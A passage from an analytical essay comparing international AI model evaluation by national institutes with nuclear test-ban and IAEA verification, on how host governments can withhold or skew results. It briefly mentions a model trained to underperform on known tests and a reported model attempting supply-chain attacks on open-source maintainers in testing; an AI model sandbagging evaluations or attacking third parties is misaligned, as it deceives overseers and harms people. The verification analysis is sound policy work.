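The institute has the most control over the test material. Its cyber suite has 95 narrow tasks in four levels of difficulty, as well as the larger simulations. On the expert tasks, the average pass rate was 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 48.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. A developer cannot easily influence the results without seeing the tasks. If it had them, it could train a model to solve them or to underperform on them. Questions about nuclear or biological weapons may also require secret information, which a government can refuse to give even to its own civilian institute.

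The choice of test can reverse the comparison between two models. Astra did much worse than Sol in the British simulation. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, in which Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour over 54,218 tasks, while Sol, apparently the same earlier model, received 73. Both results may be correct, since the tests measure different things. A government that could choose which tests its institute ran could therefore get a reassuring report without falsifying anything.

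### Staff and analysis

A government can also change an institute by replacing its people. In April 2026, the American centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in the post for only days when the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent institute, has since run the centre as acting director.

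Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By November the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in the article that ABC News carried. Supporters argue that the move could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry.

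The critics' concern is reasonable, though nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. Analysts have to make many choices that outsiders cannot see, such as which runs to exclude because of a technical fault and what to count as success. A superior who wanted a milder conclusion could influence these choices without changing the data.

Analysts also need detailed records. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents, pointed out in the same article that an agent might book the right flight but make a serious mistake in the process, which a check of the booking would miss. If the model runs on the developer's servers, some of the records needed to find such a mistake, including the model's written reasoning, may be there too. The developer can then limit the analysis even after allowing the test.

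### Publication

The clearest case of a government withholding its institute's work came in June 2026, when officials including Cairncross told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order. They also told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre kept testing models for the government. In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre still wasn't publishing its research.

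A detailed report on what a model can do in a cyberattack might help attackers choose their tools, which is a serious argument for leaving out some details. But it hardly explains why the centre had to remove an announcement that it would work with three well-known companies. Hindustan Times, which carried the Wall Street Journal's account, also describes a struggle between security officials and others over who should control testing, which better explains the removal.

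The centre still publishes some work. On 16 October, it and two security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The centre evidently still had the staff and permission to write for the public. The restriction therefore seems to apply mainly to findings about particular models, the information an international agency would need most. Such an agency would have received none of the centre's findings after June unless Washington had passed them on privately.

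The British institute has continued to publish. It tested Astra before OpenAI began releasing the model, but published its report on 28 September, 25 days after the release began and during the dispute over access. OpenAI and the British government could have used the result before it was published. Other governments in the network could have done so only if OpenAI or the British government had shared it.

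British ministers also have a say in what the institute publishes. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked it to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the risks of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but called this highly uncertain, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. Burnham had a reason to make the warning public because he was seeking support for an international agreement at the time. A prime minister who wanted to avoid alarm might have kept the letter private.

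Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This could help states that cannot afford their own institute, but they would depend on the British government for the results. They would also depend on American companies, and sometimes on the US government, for access to most of the models.

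## Where the comparison with AI testing holds and where it fails

A country that relies on Britain's test results is in much the same position as a CTBTO member that relies on another state's station. An international AI agency would be in that position with every institute it depended on. The case for worrying about this has four premises:

1. The agency cannot produce the evidence itself.
2. A host government can withhold the evidence cheaply.
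3. No other source can replace it.
4. Outsiders cannot tell withholding from ordinary delay.

If all four are true, the agency would have the least evidence about a host when that host has the most to hide. The host here is the government whose institute runs the tests, and the evidence is the institute's results and records.

This argument is an inference from the IMS record and from how national institutes worked in 2026. Published comparisons of nuclear monitoring and AI verification are relevant to parts of it, but they focus more on chips and data centres than on institutes. The conclusion also assumes that governments would deliberately withhold results at dangerous moments. If they withheld results at random, the agency would be no more ignorant at those moments than at others. The Russian outage of 2019 suggests that at least one host chose when to withhold data.

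### Could the agency produce the evidence itself?

The CTBTO cannot install a seismometer in a country that refuses one, but it can often use a site elsewhere, as it did when a station in Kazakhstan recorded the disputed event in China. Testing an AI model requires access to the model itself, and before release a closed model runs only on servers that its developer owns or rents. Without permission, an AI agency would be worse placed than the CTBTO, because no neighbouring country would have a copy to test instead.

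Still, an agency need not depend on national institutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague both employ their own inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for bilateral treaties. For AI, the paper proposes a new organization with its own inspectors and a monitoring network that would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and telemetry that companies volunteer.

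The International Monitoring System has been cited as a precedent for continuous monitoring by an institution, but it is a poor precedent for independence because the host states own and operate the stations.

The proposed network would have something physical to measure, though. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, which discusses a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, notes that advanced AI mostly relies on large data centres and a small number of chip manufacturers, which makes computing power harder to hide than code or data. An agency that monitored computing power might well learn that a company was training a large model.

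*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) gives the example of a rule that training must stop if a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level on an objective benchmark. The paper focuses mainly on verifying training through mechanisms built into chips, but someone would still have to run that benchmark on the model to learn what it could do.

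The agency's own staff could do this if they had access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the security of basic external evaluations as "nearly solved in theory". One method is to run both the evaluation and the deployed model inside protected hardware and check that the parameters and code match. Existing hardware may not be secure enough for states that distrust each other, but this looks more like an engineering problem than a permanent barrier.

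An AI agency would be harder to staff. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who develop frontier models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap makes an international agency more likely to borrow staff and results from national institutes, though it is not a reason to prefer the institutes, since they compete for the same engineers.

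The premise therefore holds for an agency that governments design to rely on institutes, but not for one with guaranteed access to models. Governments would have to grant that access, and those with leading developers have the most reason to refuse.

### What would withholding cost the host?

States have sometimes accepted very intrusive checks because refusing them seemed worse. Baker notes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that governments' tolerance for invasive monitoring depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. A government that took AI risks seriously might therefore be reluctant to withhold its test results, because its rivals could respond by withholding theirs.

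States made the nuclear agreements after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do. Baker judged in 2023 that AI security was a fairly low priority for states, so they would accept less than they did in the nuclear agreements. States that withhold information have faced few consequences so far. Russia lost no rights over its silent stations, and when American officials stopped their centre from publishing model assessments in June 2026, the main visible consequence was questions from Congress. An AI institute is a government office, usually with no treaty or facility agreement that obliges it to report to anyone abroad, so a single instruction from its government can stop it from publishing.

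Governments also have respectable reasons to withhold. Frantz, Khan and Prasad, in a volume of research papers from CTBTO (2026), drew on conversations with a CTBTO official to explain why many hosts have no facility agreement. Some fear that the sensors could reveal military movements or that others could use the data for intelligence. These reasons are plausible, although China, which funded the volume, has no facility agreement and may welcome their publication.

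An AI test can be just as revealing. It may expose a weakness in a model the army uses, or an ability an intelligence service wants to keep secret. A government can easily say it has a secret to protect, whether that is true or it only wants to hide an embarrassing result.

AI developers add a complication that monitoring stations don't have. A company whose model did well wants customers to know, so it may publish the result itself or invite another tester. If companies usually published good results, people would infer a bad one from silence. A government can prevent that inference by withholding everything. The US government's reported policy in September 2026 covered every new frontier model, so people could infer nothing about a particular model from its delay.

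Withholding information therefore carries little penalty at present, probably less than it does for an IMS host with a facility agreement in force. This premise is the most likely to change, because a serious accident could make governments much less patient with an institute that withholds information.

### Could anyone else supply the evidence?

After the Russian stations stopped sending data in 2019, Jeffrey Lewis said that the network was "too dense for one country withholding data to hide an event", according to Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019). He was right about the explosion, because its signal crossed borders and four stations detected it. But the isotopes that might have shown what exploded mostly stayed in Russia, so the network's redundancy could not make up for the missing Russian data.

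An unreleased model sends out no signal. Baker notes that the centrifuges used to enrich uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and sees no obvious equivalent for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some checks would miss large non-public deployments, such as those used for disinformation operations, cyberattacks and unsafe research.

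Adding more institutes would not solve this problem, because all institutes that want to test the same unreleased model need its developer's consent, and a refusal stops them all. A seismic station needs only its own host's cooperation to record an explosion, so one host's refusal doesn't stop stations in other countries from recording it.

Other sources may still reveal that something is wrong. Employees can leak documents, and a model that acts on the internet may leave traces on other people's systems. Intelligence agencies can also provide tips, and Baker finds that these appear irreplaceable for the IAEA's discovery of undeclared nuclear facilities. But those agencies choose what to share, and a tip still has to be investigated. The IAEA can do this properly only in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors wider access. An AI agency without similar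 inspection powers would have to ask the host's institute about the host's model.

The position changes once the developer releases the model. The table shows the usual stages, although companies can skip some of them.

| Stage | Who can test the model | What outsiders may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | The company and anyone it admits | All test results |
| Access for selected partners | Those partners, if their contracts allow it | Any results the partners don't publish |
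| Public access through the developer's servers | Any customer, within the terms of use | A version without safeguards, and full records |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with enough computing power | The training data and the developer's own test results |

Public access lets an agency open an account and test the model with its own questions, but the developer can limit or close the account. An open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the model's parameters, removes this dependence because anyone can then keep a copy, run it thousands of times and try to remove its safeguards.

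An agency could obtain the computing power it needs. Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model that the institutes tested together in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A server with eight 80-gigabyte processors has 640 gigabytes of memory, so two such servers could hold the whole model. An agency could rent them without permission from the developer or any government with an institute.

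A model is also easier to study than an explosion because people can test it again. If nobody collects the radioactive particles from an explosion, the evidence may be gone within a month. When an institute withholds its evaluation of a model, it usually only delays the evidence, because another institute can test the same model months later if the developer has kept that version and allows access.

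The delay can still defeat the purpose, because by December criminals may have used the model or a foreign state may have stolen it. Outsiders get their best chance to test an open-weight model after its release, when nobody can recall it.

The premise that no other source can replace the host's evidence is nearly true for a closed model before release, weaker once the public can use the model, and false for open-weight models.

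### Is silence distinguishable from delay?

When an IMS station that transmits continuously stops sending data, the IDC can see the gap within minutes, and no one disputes that it exists. The IDC may not know the cause, since station managers also face ordinary problems such as the harsh climates, unreliable power and extreme remoteness that CTBTO mentions in its account of training for Chinese managers.

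When an institute publishes without a schedule, a missing report is hard to detect. Suppose it publishes once a month on average, but at irregular times, so that the date of one report doesn't help predict the date of the next. The chance of a month without a report is then e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, falling to 14 per cent for two months and 5 per cent for three. An agency that waited for the 5 per cent level before becoming suspicious would wait three months, by which time the developer might have released several models.

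A frontier system's release might itself serve as a deadline. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes asking at each release whether the company notified the relevant authorities, shared its risk assessments and let outside assessors test the system. The paper says this should be manageable because most progress comes in big jumps to a new generation every one to two years.

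The questions are good, and a company that repeatedly failed to answer them would stand out. But the timetable looks too relaxed. In September 2026 Anthropic launched two models 21 days apart, and the British report on GPT-6 Astra came out 25 days after OpenAI began releasing it. If a report can appear more than three weeks after release without anything being wrong, its absence on release day is hardly suspicious. A deadline tied to release also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

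The IAEA has a better basis for its timetable. As Baker explains, the IAEA sets the interval between inspections, typically one, three or twelve months, with the aim of discovering a diversion of nuclear material before the state could finish a weapon. If an inspection is overdue, a state could have had time to turn diverted material into a weapon undetected. An AI agency would need to estimate how long a model can go untested before it becomes dangerous, and there is no agreed way to do that.

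Even with this timetable, the IAEA's report on 2021 showed that it had still not finished evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities. But the IAEA does not have to prove why a state is uncooperative. In principle, it can report a state simply because it cannot verify compliance, although Baker finds that in practice it tends to wait for clearer evidence of a serious violation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the IAEA may also start a special inspection when its information is inadequate.

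The difficulty of telling withholding from delay would therefore matter less to an agency that could act on missing information regardless of the reason. The premise holds for an agency that only received reports, and more firmly than it does for the CTBTO.

### A few hosts instead of dozens

The IMS has 337 facilities in 89 host countries, an average of fewer than four each. Even Russia hosts less than a tenth of them. Leading AI developers are much more concentrated. Most are in the United States, and most of the rest are in China. If either government stopped cooperating, the agency would lose a large part of what it existed to monitor. If a country with an institute but no leading developer withdrew, the agency might lose only some skilled testers.

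Concentration has some advantages for verification. An agreement with two governments would cover most of the important models, whereas the CTBTO has had to negotiate with dozens of hosts for 30 years. Baker adds that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than uranium supplies, processing equipment and nuclear facilities.

With so few important hosts, though, an agency is less obviously the right arrangement. In the database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, treaties between two states relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. If only the United States and China mattered, past practice would favour mutual inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reject this for AI because they expect bilateral exchanges to be insufficient for a global technology. Their better argument may be that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss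 as political. Other governments that depend on American or Chinese models would have little reason to trust what the two powers reported about each other.

Hosts are also more likely to copy one another when there are few of them. If one of an AI agency's two main hosts withheld test results, the other would probably do the same, whereas few of the test-ban network's 89 hosts would have a reason to stop transmitting because another had. The threat of losing the other's results might keep both hosts reporting, but if it failed, the agency would lose nearly all its test results at once.

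The agency also could not count on other states to press a host that broke the rules. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to request formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. The main hosts in AI are great powers themselves.

### Measuring an event and judging a model

Published comparisons stress the difference in evidence most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. There is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it occurs. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

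This contrast is a little too sharp, because seismic evidence needs judgement too. Christopher Yeaw and Ben Dando of NORSAR disagreed about the same recording of the event of 22 June 2020. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, while Dando told Brumfiel that he did not see "really strong conclusive evidence". The treaty also has no provision for calculating an explosion's yield, as Osugi points out.

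Governments can also misuse the absence of a finding. When the CTBTO first said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said this "fully demonstrates" that the American accusation was groundless. But the network cannot be expected to identify an explosion below about 500 tonnes, so the CTBTO's statement did not rule out a smaller test.

Even so, the two kinds of evidence require judgement at different stages. The CTBTO's instruments record an event first, and then experts argue about a recording that every member state can examine. In AI testing, the most important judgements come before there is anything to record, because someone has to choose the tasks, the number of attempts and the version of the model. Two institutes that choose differently could disagree about a model without having any results in common. *Mechanisms to Verify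 International Agreements About AI Development* lists three unsolved difficulties: knowing what to evaluate, building the evaluations, and getting a model to show everything it can do.

Nuclear and AI testing also differ in what a negative result rules out. The 500-tonne threshold shows that China's foreign ministry claimed too much. No similar figure exists for a set of AI tests, so if an institute announces that it found no dangerous capability, other governments cannot tell how dangerous a capability it might have missed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an agency that worked out such a threshold would soon have to do it again. The chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997, by contrast, still largely work.

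Finally, chemical inspectors often answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sample contains sarin. AI testers have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and the same capability may help a company find holes in its own security and help a criminal exploit them. A host can therefore call a capability safe without lying about any measurement.

The next three cases are invented. Each of them assumes an agency that depends on national institutes and has no access of its own.

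### An institute that never joins

If a country with one leading AI developer set up an institute but kept it out of the agency, the closest IMS case would be India, which refused to host any stations. Either absence would be obvious to everyone. Nobody in Vienna mistakes the four blank entries in the station list for a technical fault, and nobody at the AI agency would expect a report from the institute.

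The argument's conclusion doesn't quite apply here. The agency would know little about the country's unreleased models, but it would know equally little whether or not the host had something to hide. It could therefore infer something about the government's policy from this kind of refusal, but almost nothing about any particular model.

China before 2014 is also a useful comparison, because readings from its Lanzhou station helped the authorities at home years before any reached Vienna. The institute in this example could similarly keep its own government well informed, and the danger would then be that other governments were not.

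The comparison with India fails on what outsiders can learn without the host state's help. Stations in neighbouring countries can detect a large enough Indian explosion without India's consent, but no foreign institute can test this developer's unreleased model. Once the company sells the model abroad, however, anyone can examine the public version, so the agency would learn something about it even if the developer's government did not help.

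A late change of policy would also be more useful in AI testing than in test-ban monitoring. If the institute joined after five years, its developer could still submit old models that it had kept. If India started transmitting tomorrow, it would have no past recordings to share from stations that it never built.

### An institute that stops before a release

Suppose an institute has reported about once a month, then stops six weeks before its country's largest developer releases a new model. When the agency asks why, the institute blames a staff shortage. This resembles the Russian outage of 2019, which also came at a suspicious moment and for which the host gave the only explanation.

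How suspicious the agency should be depends on how often such silences happen anyway. Suppose it starts by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the government has a bad result to hide. A government with a bad result would silence its institute 80 per cent of the time, and a government without one would have an innocent silence of this length 10 per cent of the time. The probability that it is hiding something is then

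(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

or about 30 per cent. If innocent silences were rarer, at 1 per cent, the figure would be 81 per cent. The numbers are made up, but they show why an irregular institute makes a better hiding place than a punctual one.

The comparison with Russia fails once the model is released. Outsiders can test the model from the day it becomes available, but nobody could go back and sample the air at Dubna on 10 August. The government has gained six weeks and perhaps concealed how the model behaves without its safeguards. That may be enough, because a bad result during those weeks could have delayed the release. In Russia the accident had already happened, so the missing measurements could only have explained it.

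A longer gap with no obvious link to one event is harder to interpret. For example, the United States described the interruption at China's stations in 2018 and 2019 as blocking, according to Malaysiakini, while the CTBTO gave only its dates. The American centre's long halt in publishing its model assessments resembles the Chinese interruption more than the Russian one. The halt began with a known order but covered all models, so outsiders cannot link it to a bad result for any one of them.

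### An institute that reports only conclusions

In the last case, the institute reports on time before every release that the model showed no dangerous ability in cyberattacks, but the government keeps the tasks, the number of attempts and the records secret.

IMS stations send out their recordings, so other states do not have to rely on the host's interpretation of them. They would have relied on it more under an early design for a test-ban network. A United Nations document distinguished Level I data, which national experts would extract from their recordings, from Level II data, the recordings themselves, which other states would have to request. A state that supplied only Level I data would have asked others to trust its reading of its own instruments. The treaty's negotiators chose to have the raw data sent to Vienna.

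The nearest real case is the American accusation against China. Yeaw announced a conclusion and said he had looked at additional data, but did not publish them. Other governments could still compare his claim with the recording from Kazakhstan, and NORSAR did so within two days. An unreleased AI model leaves no independent recording, so the agency could not make even this partial check.

Without the test records, the agency could not tell how strongly the tests supported the report's conclusion. Suppose the report says that the model never completed a simulated attack. If the institute made three attempts, that result would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After ten attempts the limit would be 26 per cent, and after a hundred it would be 3 per cent. The same sentence in the report could therefore describe a model that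 succeeds more than half the time or one that almost never does.

A host that wanted to mislead the AI agency would probably submit a misleading evaluation rather than withhold results. An IMS host can withhold data more easily than forge it, but an AI host need only choose tasks poorly or allow too few attempts, and its report needn't contain a false statement. The report would also arrive on time, so the agency would have no missing evidence to ask about.

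## Ways to limit a host's control

An AI agency cannot check a misleading test report without the records behind it, and it cannot demand those records from an institute that has no obligations to it. Its founders could write rules to address both problems. The two nuclear agencies in Vienna, the CTBTO and the IAEA, have tried or planned versions of most of these rules. They help when a host is careless, but much less when it is determined to evade them.

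### A duty that binds from the first day

A government can withhold data most easily if it never promised to share it. The test-ban treaty's duties take effect only after 44 required ratifications, and some are still missing after 30 years, which is why Ryabkov could call the transmission of data voluntary. An AI agency could have each state's reporting duty begin when that state signs, regardless of whether others have signed, and admit an institute only after its government has signed.

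Iran's record suggests that a binding duty can limit a host's control to some extent. Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974, obliges it to account for its nuclear material and admit inspectors. Iran accepted extra monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that when Iran ordered IAEA equipment out in June 2022, it named only devices used "beyond" the safeguards agreement. The order did not cover cameras that Iran had a legal duty to accept.

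A duty that a state applies only provisionally is weaker. Iran has twice applied the IAEA's Additional Protocol without bringing it into force, stopping in 2006 and again in 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). An AI agreement would therefore need a withdrawal notice period longer than the time between a model's first tests and its release. Otherwise a government could leave as soon as it saw a bad result.

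A notice period cannot stop a government that is willing to break its commitments. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law, although the agency insisted that nothing allowed Iran to suspend their agreement. A duty to give notice still matters because it makes going silent without notice a breach, and most of the other remedies can be used only in response to a breach.

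### A delivery record for the days that matter

The test-ban treaty requires the Secretariat to monitor and report on the network's performance, but a yearly average can hide a gap in the week that mattered. An AI agency could instead publish a timeline for each model, showing when the institute gained access, when each set of test records arrived and when the company released the model. The most useful figure would be the share of test records due in the 30 days before release that arrived on time. A host could then no longer withhold records quietly and rely on a good annual figure to hide the gap.

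The IAEA's inspection timetable is a precedent. The agency aims to check stocks of highly enriched uranium every month, so by the end of July 2025 it was reminding Iran that a check was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). But publishing the delay did not end it, and by November 2026 it had lasted more than a year.

A host could game the record by reporting generously on minor models, which is a reason to publish a figure for each model as well as a total. Its developer could also release a model without warning, or use it internally for months before any official release. The agency could count time from first internal use, but it would usually have to rely on the developer for that date.

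### A date by which silence leads to talks

Under the test-ban treaty, a party can ask another directly for an explanation and must receive it within 48 hours. It can also ask through the Executive Council, which has 24 hours to pass on the request and another 24 to pass back the answer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the American analysis. An exchange through the Council takes four days at most.

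The procedure is poorly suited to missing data because it covers only suspected breaches of the ban itself and starts only when a government asks. Even if the treaty had been in force in August 2019, another state would have had to suggest that the accident at Nyonoksa might have been a nuclear explosion to use it. An AI agency could avoid this by making the first step automatic. For example, if records were missing for seven days, consultations would open on a fixed date, and no official would have to decide whether to offend the host.

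A host's prompt reply may contain little of substance, as Iran's letters to the IAEA show. On 29 January 2026 the IAEA asked for access to two sites that the attacks had not damaged and for reports on the damaged sites. Iran replied four days later that it was considering the request for access, but that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It answered another letter, about damaged sites, on the day the IAEA sent it. Inspectors reached the two undamaged sites in mid-February but none of the damaged ones.

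The rule therefore has to define an adequate answer, such as the missing records or a firm date for a visit, and state what happens if none arrives. The obvious consequence is a public notice that the agency cannot verify the model. Without a final date, governments tend to keep extending the deadline. The UK government (2026) complained that the IAEA's board had spent over a year giving Iran more time and that cooperation had not improved.

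A determined host might send one day's records to reset the count of missed days, then stop sending them again. Counting the total days missed since testing began, rather than consecutive days, would prevent this.

### Signed records that leave as the tests run

Signed records would guard against a host that reports only conclusions or deletes results it dislikes. The institute's software would sign a record of every attempt, including the task, the model version and the full output, and send a copy to the agency the same day. As with seismic data, the signature would expose later changes.

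Where the copies are stored matters as much as the signature. IMS recordings go to Vienna, so a host cannot take them back. From February 2021 the IAEA's additional cameras in Iran kept running, but the agency's recordings stayed there under its seal, and it was to see them only if Iran returned to the nuclear deal.

Governments will object that test records contain secrets. One compromise is to encrypt the most sensitive ones so that they can be opened only if both the agency and the host agree. This would let the host refuse when it matters, leaving the agency not much better off than the IAEA was. Everyone except the host would be safer if a few cleared agency staff could read the records immediately.

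Even with a signed record, the test itself could be weak. The institute could try the model privately first, then leave out of the official run any tasks on which it did something alarming. The agency could make this harder by requiring a list of tasks and attempts before testing begins, and by adding some tasks of its own. It would still have to trust that the developer had supplied the version it meant to release. Once the model was on sale, the agency could compare it, at least roughly, with the version tested.

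### Reserve sources

The test-ban treaty allows for data from stations outside the IMS. Under paragraphs 27 and 28 of Article IV, a party can ask the Secretariat to certify one of the party's own stations as a cooperating national facility. The station must meet the same technical standards as an IMS station, and the Executive Council must agree to the designation. The Secretariat arranges the authentication of the station's data, and the party pays for both the certification and these arrangements. Any party can then have the IDC call for the station's data to help clarify a suspicious event or consider a request for an inspection, but must pay for the transmission.

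This would help most when a host's neighbours take part. If Kazakhstan had certified more stations near its Chinese border before June 2020, analysts might have located the disputed event much better, and China could not have prevented it. The arrangement doesn't help with a host's own territory, because only the state that owns a station can offer it. Only China, for example, could certify stations from its earthquake network. No facilities have this status, because the Council does not exist yet.

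For an AI agency, the equivalent is a second institute or a private testing company with permission to test the same model. It needs that permission in advance, because a developer is unlikely to sign a new contract while its government is keeping its own institute quiet. Some of these backup testers should be in the developer's home country, since American organizations had access to Mythos 5.1 when the British institute did not.

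A government can defeat the whole arrangement by asking its developers to refuse all outside testers. The White House reportedly made a narrower request of this kind about the British institute.

### Benefits that stop when reporting stops

A host that keeps every advantage while withholding data has little reason to resume sharing it. The CTBTO's hosts are roughly in this position today. An AI agency could make the exchange of results conditional on continued reporting. A state whose institute stopped reporting would lose access to the other institutes' records, shared test tasks and any computing time the agency provided. Access would return on the day the institute resumed reporting.

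An automatic rule avoids the need for a vote on a powerful member. It would work best on states with a good institute but no leading developer, since they need other countries' results most. The United States could fairly easily do without the results of smaller institutes. The agency should exempt urgent warnings, because withholding news of a dangerous flaw from a silent host could harm its citizens and everyone else.

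The threat of losing benefits is weak when a host has partners who can replace them, or when it fears something worse. Heavier penalties, for example, have not brought inspectors back to Iran's damaged sites. The IAEA's board considers the Security Council's earlier resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme to have applied again since September 2025, but Iran considers their return void. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. China and Russia, both permanent members of the Council, have taken Iran's side on access. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026), a partisan report based on Iranian media, describes a joint statement that made full inspections conditional on an end to attacks and threats.

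### The IAEA's own equipment in Iran

An agency could bring its own instruments instead of depending on the host's. The IAEA brings its own cameras, measuring devices and seals. The seals show whether anyone has opened or used what they close off.

Seals work very well for the narrow purpose of showing whether machines have been used. In April 2022 IAEA inspectors found their seals intact on a group of machines at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, and concluded that the machines were not operating (IAEA, 2022). Iran then asked for cameras instead, and three days later the IAEA had installed them and removed the seals. Cameras allow a host to use its machines while the agency keeps a record of the work.

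By June 2022 the IAEA had 27 cameras in Iran to monitor the nuclear deal, including some at workshops that made centrifuge parts. It also had an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. Inspectors serviced the equipment every three months. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of monitoring the deal and applying the Additional Protocol in Iran at 10.4 million euros a year, which is modest by government standards.

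The first serious gap came in June 2021, when an incident at Karaj, one of the workshops, damaged equipment and destroyed data. Iran allowed replacement cameras in December, but the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime. Owning the cameras did not help the agency establish what had happened during those six months.

#### The removal of the cameras

On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA to remove the additional equipment. The Arms Control Association describes this as retaliation for a critical resolution by the IAEA's board. The next day inspectors took down the agency's own cameras in Tehran and at two workshops in Esfahan. They could not take the cameras out of Iran, and stored them on site with their recordings, again under seal.

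The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the existing recordings would remain useful only if the cameras were back within three to four weeks. After a longer gap, the IAEA would need much stricter checks to confirm what Iran declared. Four years later it still could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, because it had lacked access to the workshops since February 2021.

#### Access since the strikes

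Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, so Iran did not cause the first interruption to inspections. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in late August. By the end of February 2026 they had visited none of the damaged facilities and all of the undamaged ones except a power plant in the early stages of construction.

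New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its work again. It inspected Bushehr in early June and again from 12 to 15 September, but in November it still had no access to any other site. IAEA reports list many other visits since the strikes of 2025, although JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes the September visit as the only one.

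The most important missing fact is the location of Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, and it had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. The agency no longer knows how much there is or where it is. Al-Monitor (2026) explains that the agency calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge", because the material has gone unmonitored for so long that the old figures are no longer reliable.

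Satellite images are a poor replacement for inspections. They showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where one enrichment plant is. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and agreed to a visit, but the attacks the next day prevented it.

#### What ownership adds

An agency that owns its instruments can trust what they recorded before the host intervened, and it knows when and why they stopped. Russia blamed a network fault in 2019, but Iran could not do the same in 2022 because it had to give a written order to remove the cameras. Ownership therefore helps against falsification and disguised withholding, but not against open refusal, since the host still controls the doors, the power supply and the visas.

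Iran after June 2025 is an extreme case, because few hosts are being bombed by other states when they decide whether to admit inspectors. Iran's removal of the cameras in 2022 is a better guide, because it happened in peacetime after a diplomatic rebuke.

An AI agency could put its own test computers in a national institute. It would choose the tasks, decide the number of attempts and keep the records. This would guard against misleading evaluations better than any other remedy, but the developer could still cut off access to the model, either by choice or on its government's orders. The agency would be independent of the host only if it held a copy of the model in protected hardware outside the host country. Developers would strongly resist this because of the risk of theft, and their governments probably would too.

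### Thirty days without reports

An invented example shows how much these remedies would achieve together. An AI agency relies on institutes in three countries, A, B and C. A developer in country A plans to release a new model. Starting 45 days before the release, Institute A has the model attempt a difficult simulated cyberattack twice a day, and sends signed records daily. The model fails every time. Thirty days before the release, after 30 of the 90 planned attempts, the records stop.

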